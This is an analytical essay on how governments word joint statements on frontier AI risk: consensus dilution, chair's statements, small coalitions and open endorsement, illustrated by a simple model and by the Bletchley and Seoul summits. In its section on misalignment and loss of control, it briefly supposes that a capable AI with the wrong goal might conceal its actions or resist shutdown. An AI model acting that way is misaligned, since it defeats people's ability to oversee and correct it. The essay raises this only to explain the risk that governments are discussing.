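# Small coalitions, chair's statements and optional signatures as ways to state AI risk plainly

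## How governments agree on the wording of AI risk statements

Since 2023, governments have published a series of joint statements on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Most came out of summits that work by consensus, meaning a text passes only if no participant objects. Because every participant has a veto, hosts tend to dilute the wording until nobody objects. Small coalitions, chair's statements and optional signatures are ways to publish a text without giving every government a veto. Such texts may say more plainly how grave and how likely a risk is. But fewer states may support them, and the missing states may include those where companies build the most advanced AI. The group behind a text may also have less legitimacy, because others may not accept that it has the right to speak on the matter.

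The statements are nonbinding unless a text provides otherwise. A government that signs one makes a political promise that no court enforces. The statements can still have effects. For example, the *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly scientific review by more than 100 experts, exists because leaders at a 2023 summit asked for such a review.

### The risks in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology improves. Ministers, companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first AI safety summit. The roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) listed "GPT4 and equivalents" as the latest frontier systems. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so "frontier AI" in a 2026 text covers much stronger systems.

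Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or lasting loss of human control. People might cause such harm on purpose, for instance by using a model to help build a biological weapon, or it might happen unintentionally.

Misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, is the main worry about unintended harm. Training can produce it by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. This is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with the wrong goal might conceal what it was doing or resist shutdown to carry on.

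Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. It would require systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the chance, such as one with access to cloud computers and permission to run code. Bengio and colleagues report that experts are sharply divided, with some considering human extinction a plausible outcome and others thinking that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. Their review, which used evidence from before December 2025, found early signs of these abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. By September 2026, a group of national leaders was writing about AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026),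 which the President of the Republic of Finland published.

A delegation that wants to weaken a sentence on loss of control may be protecting an industry, but because experts disagree about the risk, it may also have an honest scientific objection. Outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

### From the host's draft to the adopted text

AI summits took their practices from older meetings, above all those of the G7 and G20 groups of large economies. As Boehm explains in *Whither the Gs?*, neither group has a permanent secretariat or a charter, and members do not vote. The country that holds the presidency organises and chairs the preparatory meetings, and its officials normally write the first draft. This gives the host an advantage, because it chooses the title, the topics and the initial wording, and everyone else must work to change them.

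The draft then goes to the other delegations. At a leaders' summit, the negotiators are the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas. They show the text to ministries at home and come back with deletions, additions and substitute words. Drafters put disputed words in square brackets, which stay until the objecting delegation gives way or everyone accepts other wording. A delegation can therefore get its way without winning the argument if it keeps the brackets in place for longer than the others are willing to wait.

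Governments can take days to agree on wording. Fabricius (2025) reports in *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders’ Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* that the G20's sherpas negotiated for more than five days and through a final night in November 2025 before agreeing on a text at 8.30 on a Friday morning. Under that pressure, vague wording is an easy way to reach agreement. At the 2018 G20 summit, Fortune (2018) reported, officials expected contested issues to appear only "in very broad and general terms", and a mention of the risks of protectionism looked increasingly unlikely to survive.

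To settle disputed wording in brackets, a chair can delete it, choose a weaker word or add a qualifier. Qualifiers are easy to spot in finished texts. The declaration from the first AI summit, which the UK government published in 2023 as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. Both phrases let each government decide whether, or how far, the surrounding words apply.

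At the end, the chair asks whether anyone objects. Consensus at its most basic means adoption without a vote, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, and any one of the 193 member states can break it by requesting a vote. The UN can at least fall back on voting. In March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference whose rules required consensus. Some states argued that an overwhelming majority counted as consensus, but the conference failed to adopt the treaty. The General Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions, according to *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*

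At an AI summit, the host can get around a veto by publishing the text without the objector's signature, as France did in February 2025 when the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. An objecting country's influence over the wording therefore depends on how much the host wants its signature. Hosts usually strongly want signatures from countries with leading AI companies.

### One sentence, three rounds

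An invented example shows how the changes add up. Suppose that a host circulates this sentence:

> AI systems will probably escape human control within years, with catastrophic results, and we will halt the training of any model that shows signs of doing so.

In the first round, a country with a large AI company objects to the promise. Its sherpa explains that the government has no legal power to halt training and does not want to appear to be seeking it. The host changes "will halt the training of" to "will consider appropriate measures for".

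In the second round, a country that hopes to attract data centres objects to "will probably", "within years" and "catastrophic". Its sherpa correctly points out that experts disagree about the likelihood. The host changes "will probably" to "could", deletes "within years" and replaces "catastrophic" with "serious".

In the third round, another delegation objects to "escape human control", which its minister finds too close to science fiction. Somebody suggests "issues of human oversight", a phrase that several governments have accepted before. Once the signs of escape have gone, the final clause needs tidying as well. The leaders adopt this:

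> AI systems could raise serious issues of human oversight, and we will consider appropriate measures.

No delegation asked for that sentence. It is what was left of the draft after governments removed every phrase that any of them objected to. Each change was small enough to defend, though every government but one may have supported the phrase it removed.

Real cases are harder to interpret, because a softer text does not prove that anyone objected. An early draft of the 2025 Paris declaration committed governments to "a clear monitoring" of progress on promises from earlier summits. In the final version they merely "note" those promises, as Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*. Hersey does not identify a government that asked for the change. The weaker verb was already in a draft dated 30 January, eleven days before the summit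 opened, which the AI policy news site Transformer printed in full in *Leaked*. Transformer also reported that the French official in charge of the summit had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The host may have preferred the softer text. A reader would need the earlier draft and the objector's name to blame consensus with confidence, and negotiators seldom publish either.

### Four ways around a veto

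Governments have used four alternatives to a text that every participant at a large summit must accept. They differ in who writes the text, who can block it and what a signature means.

| Route | Who holds the pen | Who can block | What a signature means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large summit by consensus (for comparison) | The host, then all delegations | Any participant | The government accepts the whole text |
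| Smaller guest list | The host, then the invited delegations | Any invited government, but nobody outside the room | The government accepts the whole text |
| Technical group of institutes | Scientists and officials at the institutes | Any member institute, or the ministry above it | The institute backs a method or a finding; its government promises little |
| Chair's statement | The chair | Formally nobody, though participants can disown the text | Usually nobody signs; a list of names shows who took part |
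| Open endorsement | The sponsors | The sponsors, until they fix the text; after that nobody | The signer takes the text as it stands |

A minilateral meeting involves a small, chosen group of states. The UK capped the Bletchley summit at 100 people from 30 countries. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says this made consensus much more difficult. But one objector can still block consensus, even among seven governments. After the G7 summit of June 2018, President Trump withdrew US support for the group's communiqué, according to Fortune.

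The technical route is to work through AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Leaders agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to link these institutes in a network. According to a UK government press release, the network's tasks included sharing information about models' capabilities and risks and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". In principle, scientists who argue over whether a test result holds have less reason to bargain over wording, but they still work for governments. Within days of the Paris summit, as CSIS noted, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

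Chair's statements are the oldest of the four devices. From 2002 to 2006, the host of each G8 summit (the G7 plus Russia) issued a personal summary of the leaders' discussion (Koch, 2017, *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*). Koch knew of no year in which leaders had prepared a joint declaration, failed to agree and fallen back on a chair's summary, so such a text need not be a sign of failure; a host can plan it from the start. Its weakness is that it may not represent any government's position. The UK published the Bletchley roundtable summaries "as Chair of the Summit, not as a UK government policy document", so even the publishing government did not adopt the contents as policy.

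The *International AI Safety Report* uses a similar arrangement, although it is a scientific review rather than a summit text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on drafts, but the independent writers had full discretion over the content. This probably helps explain why the word "extinction" appears in the report.

Under open endorsement, sponsors settle the text first and others may then add their names. The *Call for Control* appeared with 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, and with a note that it "remains open for endorsement from leaders of other countries". A government that joins later cannot change the wording. But sponsors who want many signatures will drop phrases that they expect others to refuse, so the text is diluted before anyone outside the group has seen a draft.

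Governments also combine these routes. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group discussed safety testing. The list of participants had ten countries, the European Union and ten company names, but not China. The discussion led to a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). New Zealand, which was not among the countries at Bletchley, joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, much as a late signer joins an open call.

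### Four questions for judging candour

Impressions of a text's strength are unreliable, partly because diplomatic prose is full of urgent words that aren't tied to anything specific. Asking four narrower questions makes it possible to compare texts.

1. **Does it name loss of control or misalignment?** The invented draft did, with "escape human control". "Issues of human oversight" does not, because it could equally refer to a badly supervised hiring tool. Some phrases fall in between. The Bletchley Declaration has "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which a specialist will recognise and a newspaper reader may not.
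2. **What word does it use for severity?** "Existential" and "catastrophic" are at the top of the scale, "severe" and "serious" lower, "significant" lower still. Many texts have only "challenges", or no word at all. It also matters what the word is attached to: a "catastrophic" that covers misuse by criminals is no statement about loss of control.
3. **Does it treat the risk as present, likely or merely possible?** Verbs carry most of this. Models that "pose" a risk do so now, while "may", "could" and "potential for" leave the matter open. A hedge is not always dilution. Where experts really are divided, a text that plainly reports the division is more candid than one that picks the frightening answer.
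4. **Does it attach a commitment?** "We will", with a named actor and a date, is a commitment even in a nonbinding text. "We resolve to" is looser, and governments that "note" or "welcome" something have promised nothing. Some texts put the duty on somebody else: the *Call for Control* asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release models, which commits the signing leaders to rather little.

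The chair's summary of the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control used the word "existential", said there was too little evidence to rule the risk out, and raised the possibility of pausing some development without committing anyone to it.

### The cases by date

- **1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park.** Twenty-eight countries and the European Union back a declaration, and the British chair issues separate summaries.
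- **21–22 May 2024, Seoul.** Ten countries and the European Union sign a leaders' declaration; the network of AI safety institutes begins here.
- **10–11 February 2025, Paris.** Sixty-one countries and regional blocs sign, by the count of CSIS, without the United States or the United Kingdom.
- **February 2026, New Delhi.** India hosts a very large AI summit.
- **June 2026, Evian.** France hosts the G7, a very small one.
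- **21 September 2026.** Leaders publish the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.
- **September 2026.** The UN Security Council holds a briefing on AI, and the United States and China take up a channel for AI incidents.
- **9 November 2026.** Governments and companies sign the Paris Call together; one official version is the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

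## Why a small group might speak more plainly, and what it may lose

Decades before the first AI summit, economists and political scientists were arguing about how many countries an international agreement should include. Most of their work concerns trade and pollution, where governments promise to do something costly. Signing a statement about AI risk commits a government to less, so their results apply only partly.

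### The case for small numbers

After 1945, the United States favoured agreements that almost any country could join. Kahler explains in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992) that this policy rested on opposition to bilateral and discriminatory deals, which were thought to give powerful countries more leverage over weak ones. Kahler called the alternative minilateralism, defined as a "system of governance through great power collaboration" (quoted in Falkner, *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, 2015).

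In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy*, Moisés Naím advised governments to stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact". He called this the magic number. He put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 biggest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation.

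Falkner explains that small groups may find it easier to agree because they have fewer national interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to strike, and because negotiators have less reason to posture behind closed doors. At the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, two weeks of talks among all the participants failed to produce a treaty, but at the end a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, agreed on a short political statement, the Copenhagen Accord.

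Other small groups have achieved less. Many people expected the Major Economies Forum, which brings together 17 of the largest emitters, to break the deadlock in the UN climate talks. By 2015, according to *The New “New Multilateralism”* (Patrick, 2015), it had mostly released chair's summaries that barely mentioned agreement on concrete steps. A small group that includes the main opponents may talk more easily but still find it just as hard to agree.

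Naím selected countries for their power to solve a problem. Falkner also describes clubs of countries that want to go further than the rest, and that leave out reluctant countries even if those countries could block progress. For AI, selecting by power puts the United States and China at the top, because their companies build the leading models, but selecting by willingness might leave out both.

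### An illustration: the least willing government sets the limit

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much it matters which governments take part. In the model, the wording of a risk statement ranges from 0, an empty text, to 1, the plainest warning anyone has proposed. Each government will sign any wording up to its own limit, and the limits are random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Under consensus, the text can be no stronger than the lowest of the participants' limits.

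For N governments, the lowest limit averages 1/(N + 1). The chance that all N limits lie above some value x is (1 − x)^N, and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives 1/(N + 1). The same result follows without calculus, because N random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into N + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the lowest limit lies at the end of the first piece. With 60 governments, close to the number of signatories in Paris in 2025, the average is 1/61, or about 0.02. With 22 governments picked at random, it is 1/23, or about 0.04.

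Suppose the host invites the 22 most willing of the 60 governments. The least willing of these has the 39th lowest limit of all 60, which averages 39/61, or about 0.64. Among the k most willing of N governments, the lowest limit averages (N − k + 1)/(N + 1).

| Governments that must agree | Strongest wording all accept, on average |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.02 |
| 22 picked at random | 0.04 |
| 7 picked at random | 0.13 |
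| 1 picked at random | 0.50 |
| The 50 most willing | 0.18 |
| The 22 most willing | 0.64 |
| The 7 most willing | 0.89 |

Making a group smaller does little by itself to make its statements plainer. On average, a single government picked at random would accept only weaker wording than the 22 most willing governments could agree on. The 50 most willing could agree on stronger wording than seven random ones, so leaving out ten holdouts can make a statement plainer than holding a tiny meeting would. The *Call for Control* likewise carries the names of 22 leaders who chose to sign it.

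How many governments to leave out depends on what their signatures are worth. If a text's value were its strength multiplied by the number of signatories, a text signed by all 60 governments would score about 1, one signed by the 22 most willing would score 14, and one signed by the 7 most willing would score 6. The highest score, 15, would come from a group of about half the 60. But this formula counts all signatures equally, and some clearly matter more than others in AI diplomacy.

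### Where the model goes wrong

The model leaves out bargaining between governments. A government with a limit of 0.1 might sign a text at 0.3 in return for money, a seat on a committee or help with an unrelated problem. It might also understate its limit. Scholars disagree about whether small groups make such trades easier. Falkner thinks small groups can link issues in a more targeted way. Patrick points out that large general organisations such as the UN let diplomats trade concessions across subjects, for example between development and counterterrorism. This is harder when every subject has its own club.

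Negotiators can also choose words that governments will interpret differently, such as "as appropriate" in the Bletchley Declaration. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. Such a text can seem stronger than what the least willing government would accept, but the governments have not agreed on anything more.

The single scale from 0 to 1 is another simplification. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the supposed dilemma is too simple, because the depth of an agreement has several dimensions. An AI statement can describe a risk as catastrophic without committing anyone to act. A government with a large AI industry might readily accept the word "catastrophic" once the commitment has been removed.

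The most doubtful assumption may be that governments' limits are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, because officials read the same scientific reports and copy one another's positions. If all 60 limits lay between 0.5 and 0.7, full consensus would produce wording of about 0.50 and a random group of 22 about 0.51. Even the 22 most willing would reach only 0.63. Chacha and Nussipov make a related argument about trade in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*. They expect large groups to make shallower first agreements, because their members want more varied things, but expect no such trade-off in follow-up agreements. A broad group might therefore speak more plainly about AI if new evidence or a serious accident brought its members' views together.

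### Does breadth always cost depth?

In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett predicted that in environmental agreements either many countries would promise to do very little or a few would promise to do a lot, as VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* puts it. Each country benefits from its own emissions while others share the damage, so each would prefer to let others make the cuts. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* cites an example that scholars have used, an environmental plan for the Mediterranean whose negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restrictions.

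Barrett's 2002 work on "consensus treaties" showed that countries will often do better with a broad but shallow treaty than with a narrow one. Negotiators of such a treaty choose the level of effort that gives countries the highest combined payoff, on the condition that every country takes part. The result requires a somewhat weaker concept of rationality than economists usually apply to treaties.

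Barrett's result makes sense for pollution because small cuts by many countries can add up to more than large cuts by a few. Warnings don't add up this way, because sixty signatures do not make a vague sentence clearer. A weak text that the United States and China both sign might still be useful as a basis for further talks.

Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that for many problems there is no trade-off between how many countries join an agreement and how much it requires of them. The trade-off arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven countries, ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, vote on a single limit for everyone. The middle country, the sixth, gets the limit it wants. If only the first five vote, the middle country is the third, so the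 limit is stricter.

In Gilligan's own model, one country proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member instead of a single limit for all, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited country accepts. In a numerical example, four countries would each like to emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth would like to emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to 3.465. If the fifth country joins and cuts its emissions to 1.34, the total falls to 2.182. Part of this further reduction comes from three of the original members, whose limits fall from 0.333 to 0.11 each. They gain from the fifth country's cut, so the proposer can set stricter limits for them and they will still accept the treaty.

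The example assumes that if an invited country refuses, no treaty takes effect and the bargaining continues, so no country can refuse and still benefit from the others' cuts. Gilligan admits that real treaties rarely work like this.

The historical evidence can also be read in more than one way. Falkner cites the early rounds of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, as evidence that a small club makes deals easier. But Gilligan argues, in effect, that the club was never very exclusive. Its 23 founders in 1947 made up about 60% of the world's market economies, and the core members kept nobody out for being too protectionist.

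Gilligan does expect a trade-off when members must share a single policy, and a joint statement comes close to that case because every government signs the same sentences. Gilligan's example is Europe's monetary union, where members share one money supply and governments discussed letting a "hard core" go first.

Of the four questions for judging candour, the one about commitments is the easiest to answer differently for each country. Patrick recounts that governments brought "gift baskets" of separate national pledges to the Nuclear Security Summits. An AI summit could do the same, with one country promising to test models and another to pay for research. But 60 governments can't easily sign one description of the risk if some think loss of control is likely and others think it fanciful, unless the text openly reports their disagreement.

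### Holdouts that own the technology

A group of willing governments can adopt a strong text and still lack the countries that matter most, as happened with two weapons treaties. In the 1990s, Canada and its partners gave up on consensus-based disarmament talks and negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines with other countries that wanted one. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa. Norway led a similar effort against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and 94 countries signed that ban in Oslo in December 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

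The bans seem to have influenced some holdouts, at least for a while. In 2014 the US government said it would no longer use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Five members of the landmine treaty (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) have also left it, citing the threat from Russia.

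AI is probably a harder case than landmines. A country that gives up landmines makes its own fields safer, even if other countries keep them. Most countries have no frontier AI developers to restrain, so their warning can reduce the risk only if it changes what other governments and foreign companies do. They might do this by persuasion or by setting conditions for access to their markets.

### Who has the right to speak

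Naím expected excluded countries to denounce small groups as undemocratic, but he thought the groups' defects were minor compared with the existing stalemate. *Debating “Minilateralism”* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, objected that the debate over Naím's essay had all but ignored norms and legality.

Many countries are excluded from AI initiatives outside the UN. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert panel set up by the Secretary-General, examined seven prominent initiatives of this kind. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, took part in none.

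Many of the 118 have no advanced AI industry, but an AI disaster could still hurt them. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, makes this point against Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the idea of building AI governance around a closed group of states. A biological weapon designed with AI or a catastrophic failure of control would not spare non-members. The paper adds that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy. Verification matters less for a statement, which needs no inspectors, but legitimacy matters more because a statement's force depends mostly on whether others accept it.

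The political scientist Robyn Eckersley raised similar concerns about climate talks. In Fair Observer's summary of her argument, "exclusive minilateralism" means deals among a few global powers, often made in back rooms at the last minute after wider negotiations have failed. Such deals offer a way out of an impasse but often lack legitimacy. Eckersley did not reject small groups altogether, and Falkner lists her among supporters of climate clubs.

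Patrick thinks the growth of informal groups is good on balance, but warns of drawbacks. Poorer countries lose their say in decisions that affect them greatly, and smaller countries have few ways to hold bigger ones to account. The G20, for instance, has no robust way to check whether its members keep their summit promises. Governments that neglect formal organisations in favour of informal groups may also weaken institutions they will need later.

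Patrick's other worry is forum shopping, in which governments choose whichever body suits them. The United States has long been good at this, but other countries can learn to do it. When China founded a new development bank for Asia in 2015, the US government tried and failed to stop Britain, France, Germany and Italy from joining.

A government that finds one group's language on catastrophic risk too strong can already put its effort into another. In July 2026, the Geneva Graduate Institute described four competing models of AI governance. The UN had just held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-funded standards body anchored in the United States. China had announced a new cooperation body aimed at developing countries, and the United States was leading Pax Silica, a coalition concerned with chips, computing power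 and critical minerals.

Large attendance does not guarantee legitimacy either. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 recorded 600,000 participants, but *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that it was criticized for corporate capture and for physically excluding civil society.

### Three replies

Naím responded to the charge of exclusion by proposing open accession, under which any country willing to accept the original group's rules could join a small deal. As with open endorsement, latecomers cannot change the terms. In 2003 the United States and a handful of like-minded countries launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept trade in weapons of mass destruction, and other countries could join if they endorsed its norms. Patrick notes that starting this way makes the original mandate more likely to survive as the group grows.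 For an AI statement, open accession protects plain wording, but a government that was absent from the drafting may reasonably feel that it can only accept the text as written or stay out.

Another reply is to vary the founding group. Eckersley's "inclusive" version of minilateralism would bring together, in a phrase that Falkner quotes, "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable". The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much this variety might weaken the wording. If the 60 governments were divided into six regions of ten, and the four most willing from each region were invited, these 24 could on average agree on wording of about 0.45. That is weaker than the 0.61 for the 24 most willing governments regardless of region, but far stronger than the 0.02 for all 60.

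This calculation assumes that willingness does not depend on region. It also does not meet Eckersley's hardest requirement, because the most capable countries may be among the least willing. A group that must include both the United States and China has to accept whatever limits those two governments set.

Finally, a universal body may adopt a small group's work later. Negotiators eventually brought the Copenhagen Accord into the UN climate agreements. UN Security Council resolutions came to include standards from the Financial Action Task Force, which a few governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. But the task force could put pressure on outsiders by publicly naming countries that failed to cooperate. Sponsors of an AI declaration usually have no such means of pressure. If they take the declaration to a body that works by consensus, they also expose it to the vetoes they had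 avoided, and may have to soften it.

### Two tracks for AI summits

Even people who worry about the same risks disagree about whom to invite to AI summits. Before the Paris summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, wanted the summits to remain the forum where all major governments, including China's, discuss AI safety. It hoped these governments would reach a common understanding of how severe the risks are, chiefly the risk of losing control of AI.

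In January 2025, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the summits into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, and any political declarations should concentrate there. Its members would be a small group, chosen by criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent and authority over leading developers. AI companies might attend as observers. In Track 2, a wider range of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

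The memo's possible list for Track 1 consisted of the European Union and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but none from Africa or Latin America. Velasco and colleagues acknowledged that limiting participation could look exclusive or biased, and suggested geographical diversity as one factor to consider. They also wanted summit outcomes to address the concerns of developing countries. But under their plan, countries outside Track 1 would mostly discuss AI's opportunities while Track 1 members negotiated over its dangers. A committee of Track 1 members could also propose whom to invite to Track 2.

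Velasco and colleagues expected a different criticism, that a separate track would divide AI governance artificially. They replied that advanced AI poses unique challenges and that no other forum is dedicated to it.

Their plan follows Naím's rule, since it selects members mainly for their power over the technology. Under the minimum model, there is little reason to expect such a group to speak plainly. If capability were unrelated to willingness, 16 members would agree on wording that scores about 0.06 on average, and if the leading AI countries were more reluctant than others, the average would be lower. The better argument for Track 1 is that it would keep officials from those countries talking about frontier risks every year. At a broad summit, the subject competes with jobs, culture and other topics.

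Others have suggested similar combinations. After Paris, Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down AI Safety* recommended both broad discussions and more specialised ones. Bella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House has called a universal consensus on AI governance a "no-go" in the current political climate, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*. She favours coalitions on particular issues, which could later expand through multilateral bodies.

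Governments could also address frontier risks through the UN instead of a separate small group. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes putting these risks on the agenda of the UN's dialogue. Its roadmap includes a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Using the UN would answer much of the complaint about exclusion, but it would also give more governments a chance to weaken the definitions of the risks. The plan therefore depends on how much of the defining the drafters leave to scientists.

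In July 2026, after the Paris and New Delhi summits had drawn much larger crowds, *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) renewed the call for two tracks. It argued that wider public engagement should not come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, Swiss officials told civil society groups in an online meeting before July 2026 that the format and scope were still open.

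## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023-2024: several texts from each summit

The hosts of the first two AI summits published several texts at each, so they did not have to choose between a broad text and a narrow one. In two days at Bletchley Park, the UK government issued a declaration by all the countries present, a statement on safety testing from a smaller group, a statement commissioning a scientific review, summaries of eight roundtables and an overall summary by the chair. At Seoul six months later, leaders, ministers and companies each agreed to a different text.

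Texts from the same summit share a host, a date and a general subject, so a change in the political mood can't explain the differences between them. At both summits, among the texts that governments agreed on, those with more names contained the stronger warnings, which is the opposite of what one would expect if small groups spoke more plainly.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The list the UK government published with the Bletchley Declaration has 28 countries and the European Union. The countries were a chosen group but hardly like-minded. They included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

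The Declaration opens with the benefits of AI, then turns to familiar concerns such as privacy, bias and fairness. It reaches frontier AI in the fourth paragraph, where the governments warned of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Without the word "unintentional", a reader could take the warning to be only about terrorists and criminals. The phrase about "issues of control" is in the same paragraph, but two sentences separate it from the warning, so a reader has to connect the two to see a statement about misalignment.

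The governments promised very little. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and risk-based policies in each country, though those policies might differ with national circumstances. They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate" transparency about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024, the only date they gave.

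### The smaller group on testing

The G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore, the European Union and ten companies discussed safety testing on the second day. The UK government's published list for this session leaves out eighteen of the countries on the Declaration's list, among them China, India, Brazil and all three African participants.

The resulting chair's statement contains more than the Declaration about what governments should do. Governments recognised their growing role in making sure that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, and wanted tests both before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testing capability, explore staff exchanges and share results with countries where companies would deploy a model. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models.

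Most of these plans are worded so that governments can avoid carrying them out. Governments would invest "depending on their circumstances", for example, and in several places they only "will plan to" act.

The statement came from a group less than half the size of the Declaration's, without China. Its plans are more detailed than the Declaration's, but it describes the danger more mildly. It does not use the word "catastrophic" or mention loss of control, and its strongest description is "critical national security, safety and societal risks".

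This is only weak evidence against the simple theory, because the two texts served different purposes. The testing statement builds on the Declaration and refers back to it, so repeating the warning may have seemed unnecessary. The companies' presence might also have discouraged alarming language, although nothing in the statement shows that it did.

The statement's subject probably explains China's absence better than any dispute over wording. It describes cooperation among governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Officials who discover how a model could help with a cyberattack would hesitate to share the details with a rival.

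### What the chairs published

The bluntest language at Bletchley came from the first day's roundtables, which the UK government summarised after discussing the main points with each chair. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control, whose summary mentioned an "existential threat" and a possible pause. That summary was also more reassuring than the Declaration. It described current systems as "relatively easily controlled" because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time, and said they posed no existential risk. It also said it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control. Nobody had to sign the summary, so it could include both the warning and the doubts.

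The word "existential" appears again in the summary of a roundtable on AI and society led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, where it describes an existing threat to democracy, human rights and equality. A reader who only counted strong words would mistake the passage for a warning about human survival.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable leaps in capability. Its participants thought that future systems would very likely keep surprising people and that potential benefits did not justify rushing safety testing. This was one of the stronger calls for testing, and it came from a group with a Chinese chair, although China was absent from the next day's session on testing.

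The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) covers both days and about 150 representatives, somewhat more than the hosts' cap of 100. It also records ideas that went well beyond anything the governments had agreed on:

- giving existing voluntary commitments a legal or regulatory footing
- presuming in some circumstances that a model is dangerous until somebody proves it safe
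- testing models early in their training as well as before release
- requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI used in critical infrastructure

The chair did not attribute any of these ideas to a government. That probably made them easier to publish, but readers can't tell whether one delegate or most of them supported a given idea.

Another drawback of a chair's freedom is that the chair can overstate what was agreed. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government reported that countries and companies had agreed that states would lead pre-release testing of the next models. The testing statement, published the same day, is more cautiously worded. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in external evaluation, subject to their own laws, and the companies did not explicitly promise to hand over their models. The host had an interest in presenting the summit as a success, which was easier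 because nobody else had to approve the summary.

### A scientific report that no government can veto

The most lasting result of Bletchley came from another chair's statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The countries represented had agreed to support an international review of research on frontier AI. The statement lists the Declaration's 28 countries and the EU, plus Mexico. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the review. It would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, which left governments less to disagree about.

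The UK government published the report's rules in February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Each nation present at Bletchley nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as does the United Nations. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts, but the chair appoints the writers and has the final say over the report's scope and content, including the wording.

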